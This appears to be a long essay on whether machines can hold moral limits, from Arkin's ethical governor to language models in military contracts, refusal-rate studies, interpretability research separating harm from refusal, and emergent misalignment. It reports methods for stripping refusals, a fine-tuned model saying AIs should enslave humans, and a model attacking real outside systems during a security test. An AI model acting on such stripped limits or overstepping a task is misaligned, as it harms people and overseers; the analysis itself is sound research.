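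The threshold is a bigger problem because it may exist only in the observer's description. Anyone can set it at ten civilian deaths and judge every agent in the house case by it. The system built without limits then counts as evil, and so does the rule-bound system as soon as the clerk mistypes. A machine can therefore be a moral agent in this sense without containing any limit. Floridi and Sanders show that machines can keep to a limit or break one, which few people would deny. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their own method, levels of abstraction, to argue against them by bringing out differences between computers and human moral agents. For instance, an observer who can read the governor's code sees that one person wrote each constraint and that another can switch it off.

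Functional accounts of agency make a better case. They define mental states by what they do, so a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, with or without a feeling of wanting. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) uses such accounts to argue that a robot could be a moral agent without being conscious. It would need to be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. Semler argues that none of these capacities requires feeling anything. For example, someone can pack her passport for Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, without having any feelings about Switzerland.

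Semler doesn't make the capacities easy to acquire. Having moral concepts involves at least telling moral rules from conventional ones, which most four-year-olds do better than the governor. Its prohibitions include one against attacking hospitals and another against attacking enemy units outside the mission area. A general could make an attack outside the current mission area acceptable by moving the boundary, but could not make it acceptable to bomb a hospital. The governor treats both rules as active prohibitions that block an attack in the same way. It stores each rule's origin and a paragraph of explanation, but only for human readers. Arkin's group shows that it knows the difference by requiring two people to approve any change to the constraints from the laws of war.

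Semler also says that an agent with moral understanding can explain in its own words why an act is wrong and reach the right conclusion in a similar new case. The governor can't do either, so it falls well short of moral understanding even on an account that doesn't require feelings.

### Reasons and instructions

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. In her account, an action begins with an agent's intention to act, and computers have no such mental states. They still aren't neutral, because they carry the purposes of the people who design and use them. Semler lists Johnson among the critics who seem to presuppose consciousness without saying so. If that is right, a functional account of intention would weaken her argument that computers aren't agents. It wouldn't weaken her claim that they carry human purposes, which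 fits the governor well. Arkin and his co-authors say that responsibility for the constraints lies with whoever wrote the rules of engagement and whoever translated them into code.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, bases the argument on consciousness. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing, and Véliz thinks algorithms are a partial version of one. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them, so it treats her discomfort as an instruction rather than a reason to help. A reason has to matter to the agent, and nothing matters to a thing that can't feel. Véliz says values can only be items on a list for such a machine, perhaps with numbers for their weight. The governor's ratings from 1 to 5 fit that description almost exactly.

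Semler answers that people often understand harms they could never feel. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like, and a man can grasp what a woman faces at work without having lived it. Véliz can reply that an agent needs only some experience of pleasure and pain, as someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks why that small core of experience should be necessary if the rest of our understanding comes from reasoning and from what other people tell us. The question is fair, but Semler concedes that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the case for such understanding is speculative and the dispute seems open.

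We can judge the governor without settling that question. Semler's imagined robot knows that people in pain want the pain to stop, and it treats this as a reason not to hurt them. The governor's cemetery rule specifies a target and a landmark but includes no information about why anyone would object.

Véliz also warns that if people start blaming algorithms, the designers and commanders behind them will escape blame. That is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine is a moral agent. If a robot were one, it and its manufacturer could both be to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will make mistakes and should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. This might well improve them, but Véliz points out that locking up a robot wouldn't punish it, because it doesn't value its freedom,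 and blame that works only as an error signal is closer to debugging than to punishment.

### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, give two arguments against autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however good the technology gets. One is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could reduce it to a list of rules, which nobody can. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases.

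The cemetery rule illustrates McDowell's point. Suppose an enemy mortar crew sets up among the graves and shells a clinic. The rule blocks any attack on the crew. An engineer could add an exception for weapons that are firing, but it wouldn't apply when the crew paused to reload, and it would still allow an attack if a funeral party had taken cover beside the mortar. Similarly, in Véliz's example, a robot told not to make people cry would never vaccinate a child.

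Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) points out two ways around the argument. A machine could infer its own principles from many sample cases, so that no programmer would have to state them, or engineers could copy the workings of a human brain. Semler likewise thinks the argument applies to one method of programming, not to machines in general. Both are right, and the reply is stronger now that language models learn so much from examples. But Arkin's group kept this kind of learning out of the governor's ethical components so that people could read and correct the rules. As a result, the governor has no judgement to use when no rule covers a case.

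Even if moral judgement as a whole can't be reduced to rules, a single moral limit may be simple enough to state as one. A person can live by the rule "Never torture anyone", for example. So if moral judgement can't be codified, it follows that a machine with a short list of rules will apply them badly in cases its engineers didn't foresee, but not that the machine has no limits.

### Acting for the right reasons

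The other argument from Purves and his colleagues bears more directly on what it takes to have a moral limit. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When his country goes to war, for a just cause, against a nation made up mostly of those people, he enlists, obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who behaves just as correctly but can't appreciate moral reasons at all. Something seems wrong with both men, although neither does anything forbidden, and it would be worse for an army to recruit such people as a matter of policy. A robot would resemble the sociopath, because acting for a reason requires some attitude to it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act, and they think machines have no such attitudes.

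Purves and his colleagues don't claim that this objection settles whether to use the weapons, and they allow that far better conduct by the machines could outweigh it. *Philosophical Disquisitions* compares a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement and does so 5 per cent of the time. It would be hard to explain to civilians why they should prefer the soldier. Purves and his colleagues also accept the odd result that a smart landmine able to recognise civilians would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, since only the smart mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They still think the smart mine would be better at sparing civilians.

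An agent can therefore act well without good reasons, and whether it has a moral limit depends on its reasons. The soldier in the house case holds fire because of what she owes the families, while the governor blocks the attack because a number is in the wrong column of a table. That block is a functional refusal and saves forty lives, but the families' claim on the attacker plays no part in it.

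Many soldiers, however, follow rules without thinking about them. A conscript drilled never to fire on a red cross may never have asked why. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that law and morality have much in common with automata, and that sending a robot into battle is ethically not very different from sending a more or less obedient or discerning soldier. Soldiers also don't set a high standard. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often didn't know what counted as one. Arkin aimed to do better than the average soldier, a more modest goal than moral perfection.

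The conscript's restraint may, on a given day, be only a functional refusal, as this reply says, but he can probably do more. If the medics move their patients into a barn with no red cross on it, he may well see that the rule was about the patients and hold his fire there too. The governor has no hospital recorded at that location, so the prohibition doesn't apply, and at best it counts the patients as collateral damage. Military law relies on this capacity in soldiers. Arkin and his co-authors note that a soldier can't plead that he was following orders if a person of ordinary sense would have known they were unlawful. If a conscript couldn't reason beyond his drill, he would lack a moral limit in that case, but it wouldn't follow that the governor has one.

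### Assessing one's own rules

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, reaches a similar conclusion about machines without relying on consciousness. *AI and the future of IR* (Erskine, 2024) accepts that states and other organisations can be moral agents, but criticises theorists who try to prove this by portraying states as much like people as possible. For Erskine, a moral agent can deliberate, understand the likely effects of its actions, evaluate its own reasons and act on the result. Erskine thinks today's machines lack this "reflexive autonomy", and calls both ChatGPT and the Super aEgis II, an armed sentry robot tested on the border between the two Koreas, tools of the people and states that use them. This is easier to accept for the sentry than for ChatGPT. A language model can at least produce an argument about whether a rule is good, and it is harder to say whether that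 amounts to evaluating its own reasons.

The governor fails Erskine's test because it evaluates attacks against its constraints but never evaluates the constraints themselves. It can't consider whether a rating of 5 should permit any number of deaths, whereas an army's officers and lawyers could review the table, decide that it is indecent and rewrite it. If organisations can be moral agents, the limit on attacking hospitals may belong to the army, which has stored a copy of it in the machine. It seems most accurate to say that the governor contains limits that other agents have. But if the army installed the rules only to look respectable, perhaps no agent has those limits.

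Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, draws nearly the same line, between a machine that acts autonomously and one that has autonomy. A machine with autonomy could reflect on its instructions and disagree with them, which Bellaby thinks would make it too unpredictable to use as a weapon. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, does not object in principle to holding a machine responsible, even if a mechanism determines everything it does. But the machine would need capacities much like a human being's, and Zárdai thinks it would be cruel to create such a being in order to send it to war. If either is right, an army would not want, or should not be allowed, to build a weapon that has its own moral limits.

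### What deleting a rule amounts to

If the rule about ten deaths was never the machine's own limit, the machine overrides nothing when the technician deletes it. Overriding a limit means recognising it and deciding to break it, and Arkin's two-key procedure divides these between the machine and its operators. The governor keeps displaying the constraints that the attack would break, even after the override, and two people decide to attack anyway. Arkin and his co-authors quote Walzer's remark that rights "are still standing at the very moment they are overridden", and conclude that only a human should make this decision. An operator who reads about the forty civilians, ticks the box and authorises the strike is in the same position as the commander, provided that he sees their deaths as wrong and not merely as a warning on a screen. Engineers also say "override" when an operator stops an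 attack that the governor has allowed, which need not break any moral limit.

The difference between the stripped system and the system built without limits also shrinks. In the demonstrations, the governor was a separate component, and the rest of the robot proposed to attack every enemy it identified, even when a hospital was nearby. Removing the governor leaves the same robot that a factory could have built without one. Arkin's group expected that a robot in real use would have some restraint in its other parts too, which would make the restraint harder to remove but wouldn't make it the robot's own.

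The two machines may still differ on the night of the strike. If the technician deletes only the rule, the software may still count forty civilians, though the count no longer affects anything, and someone could restore the rule in a minute. A system whose designers never thought about civilians may have no way of counting them, and adding one could take months. The governor's constraints can also be inactive, so that the prohibition on attacking hospitals and its explanation remain in memory but have no effect. These differences matter a good deal to the people involved, because a figure of forty in the log, or a prohibition that somebody switched off, is evidence of what they knew or could easily have found out, but it does not make the machine a wrongdoer.

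All of this would change for a machine with the four capacities Semler describes. Deleting its concern for civilians would be much more like Mele's psychologists replacing the gentle woman's values overnight, and its history would matter again. Nobody has built such a machine using the governor's design, and adding more constraints wouldn't produce one. Language models are a less clear case, because whatever restraint they have comes largely from training, and a technician couldn't remove it by deleting a single line of code.

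## What militaries have asked for and how often language models decline

When a language model doesn't help to bomb a house, its developer's contract may forbid that use, a separate program may have blocked the reply, or the model itself may have declined. In 2026 the Pentagon fought one supplier over contract terms and seems to have asked another for models that rarely decline, which are demands to lift different kinds of limit.

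### Contract, filter and training

A contract term is a promise between organisations. Suppose the Pentagon has promised a supplier not to use the supplier's model for autonomous attacks, and a staff officer uses it for one anyway. The model replies as it would have without the promise, because nothing in its code or training depends on the contract. If the supplier finds out, it can protest, sue or cancel the deal.

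A filter is a program outside the model, often a smaller AI model called a classifier, that checks requests or replies and blocks some of them. Arkin's ethical governor held a similar position in a robot. The language model may already have written a complete strike plan when the filter blocks it, and the officer who requested the plan sees only a blank screen.

A trained disposition to refuse is part of the model itself. After a model has learned from human writing, its developers usually train it further, in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good replies, some of which decline dangerous requests, or reward the replies that people prefer. This adjusts the same numbers that produce everything else the model writes. If the model then declines an order to plan a strike, the refusal comes from the same process that would otherwise have produced the plan.

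Therefore, only a refusal that comes from a trained disposition could count as the model's own. One could count the filter as part of the system and say that the whole product makes a functional refusal, but the model, which processed the order and could have carried it out, did not refuse.

OpenAI relied on all three when it agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes". The contract prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also runs a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, and it promises not to supply "guardrails off" models or ones without safety training. OpenAI says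 other AI companies, which it doesn't name, have reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

Limits written into a contract are hard for outsiders to assess. OpenAI published only excerpts of its contract with the Pentagon, and Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that only releasing the full contract could settle what it allows. The limit in the weapons excerpt also depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limit.

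OpenAI's other safeguard is to keep its models in the cloud, because it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* disputes this. Drones like those already flying in Ukraine often use a small on-board program to recognise a target, while the rest of the work happens in the cloud. A large model could therefore do much of the work that leads to an attack without being on the drone.

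### A request for "minimal refusal rates"

In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each agreed to develop prototypes for the US military. The Intercept (2026) obtained contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit and reported that the prototypes were for purposes including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) describes P00003, a version of OpenAI's contract, as an expansion of a two-year deal worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of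 P00003.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the final contract. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft and that OpenAI had rejected the wording before signing. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

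The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon had first said otherwise. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. When its reporters asked whether the version with the clause was final, the lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard this because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Some days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

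Without the executed contract, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted the clause. An agreement that OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text under it. The evidence that the Pentagon asked for the clause is much stronger, because Evans's own explanation is that the department proposed the wording.

It is less clear what the Pentagon was asking for. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but a refusal rate depends on what people ask. If a headquarters sends a model 999 requests about fuel and spare parts and one order to plan the strike on the house, a model that declines only the strike has done what the soldier did, yet its refusal rate is a minimal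 0.1 per cent. That model would satisfy the clause, and so would one that declines nothing. The released pages don't specify which kinds of request the Pentagon had in mind.

The clause describes a kind of model, not just what a customer may do with one, so it is a request about training and perhaps also about filters. OpenAI has publicly promised not to supply models without safety training, but that promise would still allow a version it has trained to decline less often.

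### Anthropic's two contract terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about their contract, a $200 million agreement that the company signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

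Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what happened next, based on the federal appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared its model Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, points out that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

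In the court's account, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic stop restricting what its customer could do with Claude. If Anthropic had signed, Claude would still have declined the same requests. News reports sometimes confused the contract's terms with the model's behavior. The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, quotes a Reuters summary in which the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safety guardrails from Claude, which sounds like a demand to change the software.

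The Pentagon wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose. One argument for this is that in most democracies, courts and elected officials should decide how the country fights, not software companies. A commander would also find it hard to plan around a tool whose supplier might object. Even Khlaaf, who finds national security guardrails worrying in themselves, is uneasy about private corporations making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". The department also concluded that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

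Anthropic said it should be free to sell its product on its own terms. It wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and it argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers.

Other critics think the prohibition on autonomous warfare protects very little. The AI Now Institute calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems superficial in practice, because often the only difference is a human who is likely to trust the machine's output. It argues that if Claude is too unreliable to control a weapon, it is also too unreliable to produce a target list. In the invented case, if Claude matched the supply officer to the house and the commander approved the strike, probably no one would call this autonomous warfare, and Anthropic's terms would not have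 protected the forty people. A contract limited to lawful uses would forbid the strike because it is disproportionate, but headquarters would be the first to judge whether it was lawful.

The department had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful and permanently blocked it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling lets the Pentagon drop Claude because it dislikes the terms, but not punish Anthropic for refusing to change them. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

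Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court appears not to have decided whether to rehear it by early December, so the September ruling stands.

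Anthropic, not Claude, refused the demand. The company understood it, could have accepted it, and gave reasons for turning it down. If organisations can be moral agents, as Erskine thinks, this may have been a moral refusal, though a company can also have commercial reasons for being seen to refuse.

### Counting refusals

The most detailed public measurement of how often models themselves decline military questions comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for military use and wants to eliminate such refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, March 2026) reported tests of 31 public models and three military ones.

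US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help. They aimed for questions that soldiers would ask fairly often but that a model might flag as unsafe. The results therefore don't show how often a model would decline during ordinary headquarters work.

A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". Where it found one, another language model judged what kind of reply it was:

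- a refusal, if the model declined for reasons of safety or policy
- a deflection, if it gave only a generic answer or changed the subject
- a lack of information, if it declined because it didn't know the answer

FitzGerald and colleagues counted blank replies separately. They presumed that these came from filters, which they note are much easier to change or remove than a model's core behaviour. Here are some of the results, as percentages of the 221 questions:

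| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Lacked information | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 12.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
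| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Of all the public models, DeepSeek R1 had the highest answer rate and GPT 5 Nano had the lowest. The rates vary so widely that it makes little sense to give a single refusal rate for AI on military requests.

The separate columns for blanks and deflections help in deciding what counts as a refusal. Claude 4.5 Sonnet left more than half of the questions unanswered, but nearly a quarter of those failures were blanks, which were probably caused by a filter rather than the model. Deflections are harder to classify. A soldier who answers an order to strike with a page of general remarks about air power has not complied, but she may be stalling or may not know how to carry it out. The same is true of a model, and MiniMax M2 deflected about one question in five.

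Few replies to the veterans' questions reported a lack of information. That category was more useful for a second set of 1,047 questions written by a language model, many of which contained invented terms or had no possible answer. One asked for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming a carrier. Some models often replied that they lacked the information, but gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, never did. It refused 98.9 per cent of the set on grounds of safety or policy, including many questions it could not have answered, so its refusals can't have depended much on whether it had dangerous information to give.

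The wording of the questions also had a large effect. For a third set, FitzGerald and colleagues had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions, and every model they tested answered a larger share of the variations than of the originals. The share rose from 4.2 to 15.9 per cent for GPT 5.2 and from 17.5 to 69.3 per cent for Cohere's Command R+. A contract that promised "minimal refusal rates" would therefore mean little unless it specified the questions.

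A high refusal rate in this study also doesn't show that a model has a conscience. FitzGerald and colleagues consider all of the veterans' questions legitimate military queries, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise a request it ought to decline. The rates suggest that some developers trained their models to avoid the subjects of violence and weapons, which is different from recognising that a particular killing is wrong. Refusing may still be sensible for a public chatbot, which can't tell whether a user is a sergeant or a teenager. The strike on the house is wrong because of the forty people and the empty road. A model that refuses to help with it but would also refuse to explain an ordinary ambush hasn't shown that it can tell the two apart.

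The study has other limits. EdgeRunner sells an alternative to the models that did badly, and it has kept the veterans' questions private, so outsiders can't easily check whether every question is as legitimate as the company believes. The public versions of these models may behave differently from the ones the Pentagon receives, and developers have since released successors to many of the models in the table.

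Vals AI's more recent *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) includes newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The independent evaluator tested 14 models from eight developers (EconoTimes, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026). About half identified targets when asked directly (Terrill, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, 2026). Identifying targets in images is a different task from answering a veteran's written question, so comparing the two studies can't show whether models became more or less willing to comply over the year.

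### Designing a military model from the ground up

A model's trained tendency to refuse can persist through further training, as it did in EdgeRunner 20B. The company EdgeRunner made this model by training gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on military material. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions and the original refused 97.0 per cent, so the extra training made almost no difference to how often it declined. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company made from a model by the French developer Mistral, refused about a third. FitzGerald and colleagues give no figure for the original Mistral model, so it isn't clear whether EdgeRunner's training lowered the rate or the Mistral model already refused less often.

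EdgeRunner's researchers also altered EdgeRunner 20B to refuse less often. Removing most of its refusals made it only slightly worse at other military tasks, but removing nearly all of them made it much worse. The altered model resembles the stripped system because OpenAI had trained it to decline and the researchers later removed most of its refusals. Unlike the technician who deleted the rule about ten deaths, they could not remove the whole limit without damaging the model's other abilities.

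They therefore recommend designing a military model "from the ground up", with post-training that includes none of the safety data that teaches models to decline such requests. This is the closest proposal in the published research to a system built without limits, at least on refusals, though such a model might still have moral concepts. They argue that soldiers may need an answer quickly and in danger, that military action is violent by nature, and that people who defend against terrorists have to understand how terrorists operate. A model that refuses to discuss these subjects could therefore lead to deaths, including those of civilians.

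FitzGerald and colleagues write that many of the usual protections against such things as harassment, sexual material, deception, the exposure of personal information and unlawful impersonation "can and should be preserved". They would leave out only the behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. The resulting model could still make functional refusals. It might refuse to impersonate a real person but help plan an air strike, much as the system built without limits rejects an expired authorisation code but accepts an order to kill the families.

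FitzGerald and colleagues' standard for what to leave out also covers a disposition to decline unlawful strikes, because that disposition stops soldiers from carrying out a mission when the mission is unlawful. They would presumably reply that they mean legitimate requests, since they write that a model must not refuse a "legitimate query". But if the model's training includes no examples of declining to help with violence, the people who send the requests mainly judge which ones are legitimate, and headquarters thinks its order to bomb the house is legitimate.

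## Whether leaving out refusal training leaves out moral concepts

A military model built with EdgeRunner's method might help bomb the house and still, if a staff officer asked, explain well why bombing it is wrong. It could do this only if it had learned moral concepts from something other than refusal training.

### What a target classifier lacks

A target classifier is a program that sorts what a sensor picks up. Engineers choose a list of labels, such as "tank", "truck" and "person", and show the program thousands of images that people have labelled. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Given a picture of the house, it might return "building, 94 per cent".

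A weapon that runs on an image classifier of this kind lacks moral categories in the most literal sense. "Wrong" isn't one of the classifier's labels, and the images couldn't teach it that concept. Engineers could add the label "civilian", and the program might learn to apply it based on clothing or the absence of a rifle, but that would only give it another way to sort shapes.

In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of passages that include novels, court judgments, war memoirs and family quarrels. Training slightly adjusts the model's numbers after each mistake. Suppose one passage runs, "He had promised her the money, and when she found out he had spent it she felt". The model will predict the next word better if it has learned that people resent broken promises. At this stage it hasn't been taught to decline anything, and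 it will continue a threat as readily as an apology. Refusals come mostly from the second stage, post-training.

Leaving refusals out of post-training does not change pretraining, in which the model read about promises, cruelty and murder. But pretraining may supply only scattered associations, and the model may need refusal training to combine them into anything like a concept. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out.

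### Harm and refusal inside a model

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined chat models from three public families, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. As a model reads a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each word. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and prompts that the model handles similarly tend to give points that are close together.

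After a user's request, the software adds a few markers that close the user's turn. The markers have no meaning of their own, but when Zhao and colleagues deleted them, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that refusal develops at the markers, after the model has processed the whole request, so they compared the hidden state at the last word of the request with the hidden state at the last marker.

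Separating harm from refusal required cases in which the models had made mistakes, either accepting harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. At the last word of the request, the hidden states for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests. At the last marker after the request, they were close to those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The earlier hidden state therefore mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the later one mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

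Points can lie close together for many reasons, so the researchers also intervened. They averaged the hidden states of harmful requests, averaged those of harmless ones, and subtracted:

harmfulness direction = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to a hidden state while the model is running. Zhao and colleagues also found a refusal direction, which separates refused prompts from accepted ones. According to their conference slides, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean they were the same direction. A similarity of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

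Steering along either direction made the models refuse innocent requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions had different functions. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

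The slides also cover a request about making a bomb, where the normal answer is "Certainly". The refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which literally means that making a bomb is harmless. But the direction probably just pushes the model towards words people use when refusing, whatever the question. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in this shallow way, and that it would be interesting to know whether language models have a concept of declining. If they don't, the refusal rates in the last section measured less than the word "refusal" suggests.

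In the experiment most relevant to a military model, the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests. The models complied, but their internal sorting of requests into harmful and harmless barely changed. If this holds generally, EdgeRunner's altered model, which had lost most of its refusals, may well have kept whatever it used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *HARC* (2026), a later paper, also treats harm and refusal as separable, and describes a training method that ties them together to make a model harder to trick.

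Zhao and colleagues tested only chat models, which had already been through post-training. Their results show that a model can keep a sense of harm after it loses refusal, but they don't show that a model that never learned to refuse would have formed one. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies from one kind of danger to another, so the models may have several loosely related categories of harm rather than a single concept.

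A bigger gap for military purposes is that a harmful act isn't always wrong. Killing the supply officer would harm him whether he was on the empty road or in the house, so a model that registered only harm would flag both strikes, along with nearly everything else an army asks for. It would need a finer category, closer to "excessive" or "innocent", to tell the strikes apart, and nobody seems to have looked for one in this way.

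### Narrow training and general malice

In other experiments, training on one subject changed how models behaved on very different ones. In the best-known case, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on example replies that gave users code with security holes without mentioning them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, and it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Training on a version in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not have this effect.

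The model still seems to have moral concepts. If the training had erased the difference between helping and hurting, the model's advice should have become careless, and good about as often as chance allows. To give harmful advice on one subject after another, it has to keep track of what would hurt people. Training on code with the same holes did not have this effect when the code was for a security class and nobody was deceived. So the model trained without that context seems to have learned something about betraying the user, and not only about code.

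A more modest explanation, which Zhao and colleagues suggest in their online summary, is that such training may act on refusal signals shared across all topics, so that weakening them in one area weakens them everywhere. That would explain why a model trained to accept one kind of dangerous request starts accepting others. It doesn't explain malice nobody asked for, and Betley and colleagues found that their code-trained models behaved differently from models trained to go along with harmful requests.

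The model may instead be playing a villain. Its training data includes thousands of stories with villains in them, and secretly sabotaged code is what a villain would write. If so, "turning against morality" overstates what happened, since the malice belongs to a character the model is imitating. But a model that couldn't tell cruelty from kindness could not keep a villain consistent, so this explanation also requires the model to have moral categories.

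In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the change as broad but also uneven from one question to the next. They could partly predict how badly a model would do on a given question from its internal activity on that question before the narrow training, even when the model had only been pretrained. This fits the idea that narrow training brings out something the model had already learned from human writing.

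EdgeRunner's researchers want to drop refusals about violence while keeping the protections against harassment and deception. The experiments on narrow training are a reason to test this for side effects, but they don't show that it would fail, because leaving examples out is different from training a model on bad ones. If the security-class result carries over, it may matter whether the examples of planning strikes make clear that the strikes are lawful.

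### A right answer and a wrong action

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could hack into a practice network when Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a software project belonging to someone outside the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

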